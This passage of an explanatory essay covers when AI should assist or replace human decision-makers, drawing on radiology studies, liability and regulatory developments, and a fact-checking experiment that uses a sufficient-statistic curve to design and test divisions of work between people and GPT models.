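Other researchers think AI should remain an assistant. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of 21 studies, found that AI performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or a triage tool. AI improved the accuracy of human readers, especially less experienced ones, more consistently than it matched or beat them on its own. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reaches a similar conclusion about broken bones, where AI mainly helps readers find fractures they would otherwise have missed.

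Outside radiology, Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones. Doctors may find it easier to make good use of a marked polyp than of a probability. When software marks a possible polyp, the doctor can look at that spot again straight away, whereas a probability of 40% doesn't show the doctor what to check.

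These results show that AI assistance does not always fail as it did in the chest X-ray experiment. However, most of them come from comparing assisted doctors with unassisted ones. A hospital deciding how to assign its cases also needs to know whether the AI alone would have done as well for less money, and whether assistance helps in some cases and harms in others.

The systematic review has its own weaknesses as evidence for AI assistance. Eighteen of its studies were retrospective, only one was a randomised trial, and none measured whether patients were better off.

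Its warning against relying on negative AI results alone is harder to dismiss, because the risk depends on how common the condition is. Suppose an AI detects 80% of findings and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients:

| Out of 1,000 patients | 15% have the finding | 1% have the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the AI | 795 | 893 |
| Missed findings among them | 30 | 2 |
| Share of cleared patients with the finding | 3.8% | 0.2% |

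Suppose a radiologist who read the images the AI cleared would catch half of the findings it missed, without raising any false alarms. Having the radiologist read them would cost $7,950 in the first hospital and catch 15 findings, or $530 per finding. In the second hospital, it would cost $8,930 and catch one. Letting the AI clear patients alone could therefore be sensible in the second hospital but a mistake in the first, even though both use the same AI.

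Patients may also object to the AI deciding alone. Nina Kottler, a radiologist quoted in Radiology Today, says patients don't want autonomous AI systems to perform their care. The assignment problem doesn't include such preferences, although a hospital could add them as a penalty for using the AI alone.

### Liability and regulation

If only the AI has read an image, it is unclear who should be responsible for a missed finding. *From resistance to reliance* reports interviews with 18 radiologists, 15 of whom stressed the importance of human control and oversight. Nine said they would take full responsibility for errors involving AI, while four thought developers or producers should be accountable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible and another 41% wanted the manufacturer to share responsibility.

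Liability could change the best assignment without changing anyone's accuracy. In the invented example, a radiologist was worth paying for if a false negative cost more than $200. If lawsuits made the AI's false negatives 50% more expensive than a radiologist's, the AI's loss would rise from 16 to 24, and the radiologist would be worth paying for if a radiologist's false negative cost more than about $77.

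Some European hospitals can already let AI decide whole cases. According to Healthcare in Europe, ChestLink is certified for sale in Europe and identifies normal chest X-rays so that radiologists can concentrate on the others. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which argues for AI teammates instead of AI doctors, reports that ChestLink has a sensitivity of 99.9%. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports on normal breast screening exams without direct review by a radiologist. Both products handle only cases that look clearly normal, and the chest X-ray experiment also supports using AI alone most strongly for such cases.

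Recent U.S. decisions concern a different kind of tool. Palmer (2026) reports in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the Food and Drug Administration granted breakthrough device designation to two systems that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports for radiologists to review. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for another system in November. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but does not itself allow a company to sell the product.

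Reviewing a draft is a form of assisted reading, so radiologists could make the same updating errors when they do it. But a draft might save time, which CheXpert's predictions did not. If a draft halved the cost of a reading in the invented example to $5, assisted reading would become the cheapest option when a false negative cost between about $167 and $250, even though radiologists with AI would make worse decisions than radiologists without it.

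## A fact-checking experiment that designs the division of work without a belief model

The radiology assignment compared three arrangements that the radiologists had already tried. A hospital may want to predict the results of an untried one, such as letting the AI decide the easy cases and having radiologists judge the rest without seeing its predictions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a way to predict the results of many such arrangements from a single measured curve, without modeling how people revise their beliefs. Its experiment tested members of the public, who used an AI to help them judge whether statements were true.

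### One curve for dividing the work

Suppose the AI gives each statement a probability x of being true, and these probabilities are calibrated, so that 80% of the statements it rates at 80% are true. The curve V(x) is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x.

An AI that decides alone calls a statement true when x is above 50% and false otherwise, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide a case when this probability is higher than V(x), and a person should decide it otherwise.

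Someone who updated correctly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. If V(x) is below the AI's own accuracy, people must be overriding the AI when they should follow it.

V(x) doesn't show why they do this. They may distrust the AI, trust themselves too much, or stop looking carefully once they see a confident prediction. The rule for dividing the work is the same in each case, so the researchers call V(x) a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it contains all the information about people's behaviour needed to divide the work.

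The data are also easier to collect than in radiology, because nobody has to judge the same case twice. A designer needs to know how often the AI makes each prediction and how often people are right when they see it.

### The first stage

In July 2024, the researchers recruited 1,501 American adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person judged 30 statements from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that some annotators wrote from Wikipedia pages and others labelled as true or false. About 65% of the statements were true.

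The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and compared the probabilities it assigned to answering "true" and "false". They then adjusted the results to match actual frequencies.

Participants saw the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, and reported their own probability on a slider. Anything above 50% counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and could win a further $20 in a lottery that rewarded accurate probabilities. After each statement, they saw the right answer.

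Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% that the AI would have achieved alone. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others:

| AI's probability (x) | AI alone correct | People correct, V(x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

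People were more accurate than the AI when it reported a probability between 33% and 69%. Outside this range, they would have done better to copy its answer.

### How much to tell people

The designer must also choose how much of the AI's prediction to show. One option is to group several predictions and report only their average. Whether this helps or hurts depends on the shape of V(x).

Suppose the AI rates half of a set of statements at 57% and the other half at 81%. If people see these numbers, they judge about 64% of the first half correctly and 79% of the second, or 71.5% overall. If they see only the average, 69%, the curve predicts that they will judge about 69% correctly. Hiding the difference lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, because people no longer know when to rely on the AI and when to rely on their own search.

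The loss occurs because V(x) is *convex*, meaning a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve. Showing the predictions separately gives the accuracy on the line, while showing their average gives the accuracy on the curve. If V(x) is convex everywhere, full disclosure is at least as good as any way of grouping the predictions.

A curve can fail to be convex if people make much less effort when the AI is confident. The researchers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters made better decisions with a less precise AI. The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it reported a 50% probability. However, this drop in effort was not enough to make disclosure harmful, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96).

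The best amount of disclosure also depends on the designer's goal. For a designer who wanted people to agree with the AI as often as possible, the relevant curve would show the chance of agreement. That curve was not convex in the experiment, and the best policy would have used only two messages, one for predictions up to 52% and one for higher predictions.

### The assumption that only x matters

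The researchers predict accuracy under an untried policy by assuming that accuracy depends only on x. For this to hold, someone who sees "70%" must be equally likely to be right whether the AI rated that statement at exactly 70% or the number is an average of statements rated at 50% and 90%. The wording must also have no effect on accuracy.

The assumption can hold even if people update incorrectly. Someone who gives the wrong weights to two signals that are independent given the truth still responds to the AI only through x. The assumption also allows for people making less effort when x is close to 0% or 100%.

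Overlap between the signals can break it. The researchers give the extreme example of a person whose own signal always matches the AI's. Compare two situations in which this person sees x = 50%:

- The AI is completely unsure about every statement. The person's own signal is also 50%, so they can only guess and are right half the time.
- The AI is certain about every statement, with half at 0% and half at 100%, but the designer shows only the average. The person's own signal is also 0% or 100%, so they are always right.

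The same x leads to an accuracy of 50% in one situation and 100% in the other, so V(50%) has no single value.

The correlation between the fact-checkers' unaided judgements and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Radiologists and their AI read the same X-ray, and their signals overlap much more. A V(x) curve from radiologists who saw the AI's predictions could therefore seriously underestimate how well radiologists would do without those predictions.

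This problem affects the decision about which cases to automate less, provided that people see the AI's exact prediction on the remaining cases, because their accuracy then comes directly from the measured curve. But people may respond differently to a prediction of 60% once they no longer see the cases where the AI is confident.

### Five policies

In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) used the first-stage curve to design five policies and predict how accurate each would be. They registered the policies and their cut-offs before running the second stage, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They had planned to test four policies, and added the "stoplight" policy to make the test harder.

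In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under every policy, in random order.

| Policy | Cases the AI decides | What people see on the rest | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation with disclosure | Below 33% or above 69% | AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation without disclosure | Below 40% or above 67% | Average for these cases (57%) | 74.8% | 74.7% |
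| Disclosure only | None | AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Stoplight | None | One of three averages (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No AI | None | Share of all statements that are true (65%) | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, which is a good record, though some of the five were easier to make than others. Under the first two policies, the AI decides about half of the statements or more. The researchers calculated its accuracy on these statements from its calibrated probabilities in both columns, so only the accuracy on the remaining statements could differ from the prediction.

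The stoplight policy is a better test because most of its participants saw numbers that did not reveal what the AI had reported for that statement. The curve predicted that they would be right 73% of the time after seeing "24%" and 79% after seeing "81%". The actual rates were 73% and 78%. Predictions based on people's accuracy without AI on the same kinds of statements would have been 61% and 74%.

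Together, the five misses are larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.01). The miss for disclosure alone is weak evidence about the assumption, because the "prediction" was the first stage's accuracy under the same policy. The participants or the procedure may have changed. The miss for the policy without AI is more informative. People did better than the curve predicted, and the researchers think this is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people. The assumption rules out this kind of overlap. The effect was modest here, since accuracy without AI would have been 73.5% if the two signals had been perfectly correlated, well above the measured 68.9%.

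### Where the gain comes from

Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident, without showing people any of its predictions, raised accuracy from 68.9% to 74.7%. Showing people its predictions on the remaining cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.44). A prediction of 45% or 60% gives people little information, so V(x) changes little in the range where people should decide.

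People still raised accuracy under the best policy by 1.6 percentage points over the 73.3% the AI would have achieved by deciding every case. Participants spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement under this policy, counting the automated statements as zero. Over 100 statements, that is 33 minutes of human time for 1.6 more correct answers, or roughly 20 minutes for each. The design problem maximises accuracy alone, so it doesn't account for this time, whereas the radiology assignment does.

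If a newspaper or online platform insists that people make every decision, showing them the AI's predictions is worthwhile, because it raised accuracy by 3.5 points. The three-message stoplight did as well as the exact probabilities.

The curve also accounts for what people infer from the cases they receive. Suppose the AI may only approve statements as true, and people must judge the rest without seeing its predictions. The best policy would then be for the AI to approve every statement with a prediction above 58%. People who know this can infer that the remaining statements are more likely to be false. The curve predicts that they will be right 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.2% if they judge as they did without AI. The radiology assignment does not account for such changes in expectations.

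Tailoring the policies to different people would improve accuracy little. When the researchers grouped participants by their understanding of the instructions, effort, earlier performance and overconfidence, and calculated the best cut-offs for each group, predicted accuracy rose by at most half a point.

### How many mistakes come from faulty updating

V(x) shows that people under-respond to a confident AI, but the gap between V(x) and the AI's accuracy doesn't measure all the accuracy they lose through their mistakes, because someone who combined the two signals correctly might do better than either signal alone.

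To estimate this loss of accuracy, the researchers trained a statistical model to classify statements from two numbers, the AI's probability and the one a participant reported after seeing it. The model was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the participants themselves across both stages, so it made 7.7% fewer mistakes.

This is a lower bound on the share that comes from faulty updating, because participants also knew everything behind their own report.

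The model was also barely more accurate than the best policy, which reached 74.9%. Once the AI decides the cases where it is confident, collecting people's probabilities and having software combine them with the AI's would therefore add little here.

Another possible remedy for under-response is to exaggerate the AI's predictions. The researchers calculated how a designer would do this if people's reactions to each number stayed the same. The AI would report 100% whenever its real probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or lower. The designer would expect an accuracy of 74.7%, but participants who learned what the exaggerated numbers meant would be right only 73.3% of the time, slightly less than with unexaggerated predictions. This is because they would correct for the exaggeration and could no longer tell a 75% from a 95%.

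In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring, like Kong and colleagues, suggests training AI to focus on information that people are not already using. This would reduce the harm from correlation neglect and also make the assumption behind V(x) more realistic.

### What changes with a stronger AI

V(x) describes people, so the researchers could reuse the curve with a different AI. They repeated the analysis for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. There were no new participants, so all the figures for assisted people are predictions.

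| AI | AI alone | People see every prediction | Best division of work | Share decided by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, showing people every prediction and letting them decide was slightly better than using the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the same approach would be 3.4 points worse than the AI alone, because people would overrule the AI on many statements where it was right.

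People would still decide about one statement in seven under the best policy, but the gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4 (calculated before rounding). Most of the statements left to people have probabilities near 33% or 69%, where people and the AI are about equally accurate.

The calculation may overstate even this small role for people, because it assumes that people who see "50%" are right 62% of the time whichever AI produced the number. GPT-4o had no internet access, while participants reported using outside sources for nearly two thirds of the statements. Some statements that GPT-4o couldn't settle were probably easy for them to look up. A statement that GPT-5.6 Sol can't settle after searching the web is likely to be hard for people too, so their accuracy on those statements could be well below 62%.

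The table may also understate the AI's accuracy. The researchers couldn't obtain GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities for "true" and "false" directly, so they asked it to state a number. When they did the same with GPT-4o, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%. They also examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database, and the database was wrong or ambiguous on 12 of them. If that share is typical, the AI's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%.

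### Overconfidence or distrust?

Designing the division of work doesn't require knowing why people under-respond to the AI, but training them does. They may give the AI's evidence too little weight or their own evidence too much. Either error leads them to overrule the AI too often, and V(x) can't be used to tell the two errors apart.

The participants' reports suggest overconfidence. When they said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time, and when they said it was certainly true, it was false 16% of the time. The errors were largest among people who didn't use outside sources.

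To measure the two causes, the researchers returned to a model of beliefs. They had not registered this analysis in advance. No participant judged the same statement with and without the AI, so they compared whole groups in three steps:

1. Under the policy without AI, a participant's report depends only on their own signal. The researchers recalibrated these reports. If statements that people rated at 10% were true 30% of the time, they treated the own signal as 30%.
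2. They estimated the range of own signals for statements with a given AI probability, allowing for the lower effort that people make when they see the AI's prediction.
3. They matched these signals by rank to the reports of people who did see the prediction. Suppose that, for statements the AI rates at 80%, one fifth of own signals are below 45% and one fifth of reports are below 50%. Then a person with an own signal of 45% who sees the AI's 80% must report 50%.

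This method assumes that everyone uses the same updating rule and that a single number can summarise each person's own signal.

The estimated rule responded far too strongly to the participant's own signal and only slightly too weakly to the AI. Correcting the overconfidence in the participant's own signal would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, correcting the response to the AI would raise it by 0.1, and correcting both would raise it by 2.2.

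The researchers also fitted the simpler log-odds equation and found a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on the participant's own signal. To see the effect of these weights, suppose true and false statements are equally common, a person's own evidence justifies a probability of 27%, and independent evidence from the AI justifies 80%.

| Weight on AI (b) | Weight on own signal (d) | Final belief | Classification |
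|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 38% | False |
| 1 | 1.6 | 45% | False |
| 0.8 | 1 | 53% | True |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | True |

A person who updates correctly answers "true". Correcting only the weight on their own signal is enough to change the wrong answer, but correcting only the weight on the AI is not.

The conclusion depends on taking the slider reports literally. Some people may believe that a probability is 20% but drag the slider to 5% because they have settled on "false". If they exaggerate all their beliefs like this, both estimated weights will be too high. A weight of 0.5 on the AI and 1 on the person's own evidence produces the same classifications in this example as 0.8 and 1.6, but would mean that the person treats their own evidence correctly and gives the AI half the weight it deserves. The lottery gave participants a reason to report their real beliefs, but most of them probably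 thought more about the 35 cents, which depended only on being on the right side of 50%.

### Why the radiologists look different

In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists put a weight of 0.26 on the AI (b) and 0.88 on their own signal (d). Both the radiologists and the fact-checkers show automation neglect, because b is below d in each group. But the radiologists appear to discount the AI, while the fact-checkers appear to exaggerate their own evidence.

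The Danish experiment also suggests that experts distrust AI. Physicians saw the same evidence randomly labelled as coming from an AI or a dipstick, and they responded less to it when it carried the AI label. Overconfidence in their own judgement can't explain this difference by itself.

The fact-checking researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Nobody has tested this hypothesis by giving both groups the same task.

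Other evidence doesn't fit this explanation neatly. In the face experiment by Kovach and colleagues, members of the public gave the AI a weight of only 0.51, but their AI showed just which answer was more likely. The fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability and answered questions to check that they understood it. They also saw the right answer after every statement, while the Danish physicians received no feedback. Clear information about the AI may therefore matter as much as expertise, although V(x) changed little as the fact-checkers gained experience.

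Experts can be overconfident too, which may be why Martin found smaller gains from AI among radiologists with poorly calibrated beliefs.

Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured people's own signals. Suppose a person's evidence justifies 25%, but overconfidence leads them to report 15%, both without the AI and after seeing an AI prediction that adds nothing. The radiology method starts from the unaided report of 15%, so d is 1 and the overconfidence doesn't show up. The fact-checking method starts from the calibrated 25%, so d must be about 1.6 to reach 15%. A d close to 1 in the radiology study therefore doesn't show that radiologists judge their own accuracy correctly.

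This difference in method could explain much of the gap in d, but not the radiologists' low b. An overconfident fact-checker measured the same way as the radiologists would have a d of about 1 but still a b of about 0.8. Recalibrating the radiologists' unaided reports brings their b to 0.60, much closer to the fact-checkers', but the recalibrated model fits the data badly.

Overlap in evidence is another possible explanation. Radiologists know that the AI has processed the same X-ray, so some may partly discount its prediction. The selected radiology model assumes that none of them do, so it would record a sensible discount as a low b. The fact-checkers had less overlap to discount, since their evidence often came from a web search that GPT-4o could not make. For the same reason, their experiment can't show whether they would have counted shared evidence twice. The correct belief was nearly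 the same with or without an allowance for overlap, so ignoring it would have caused almost no additional mistakes.
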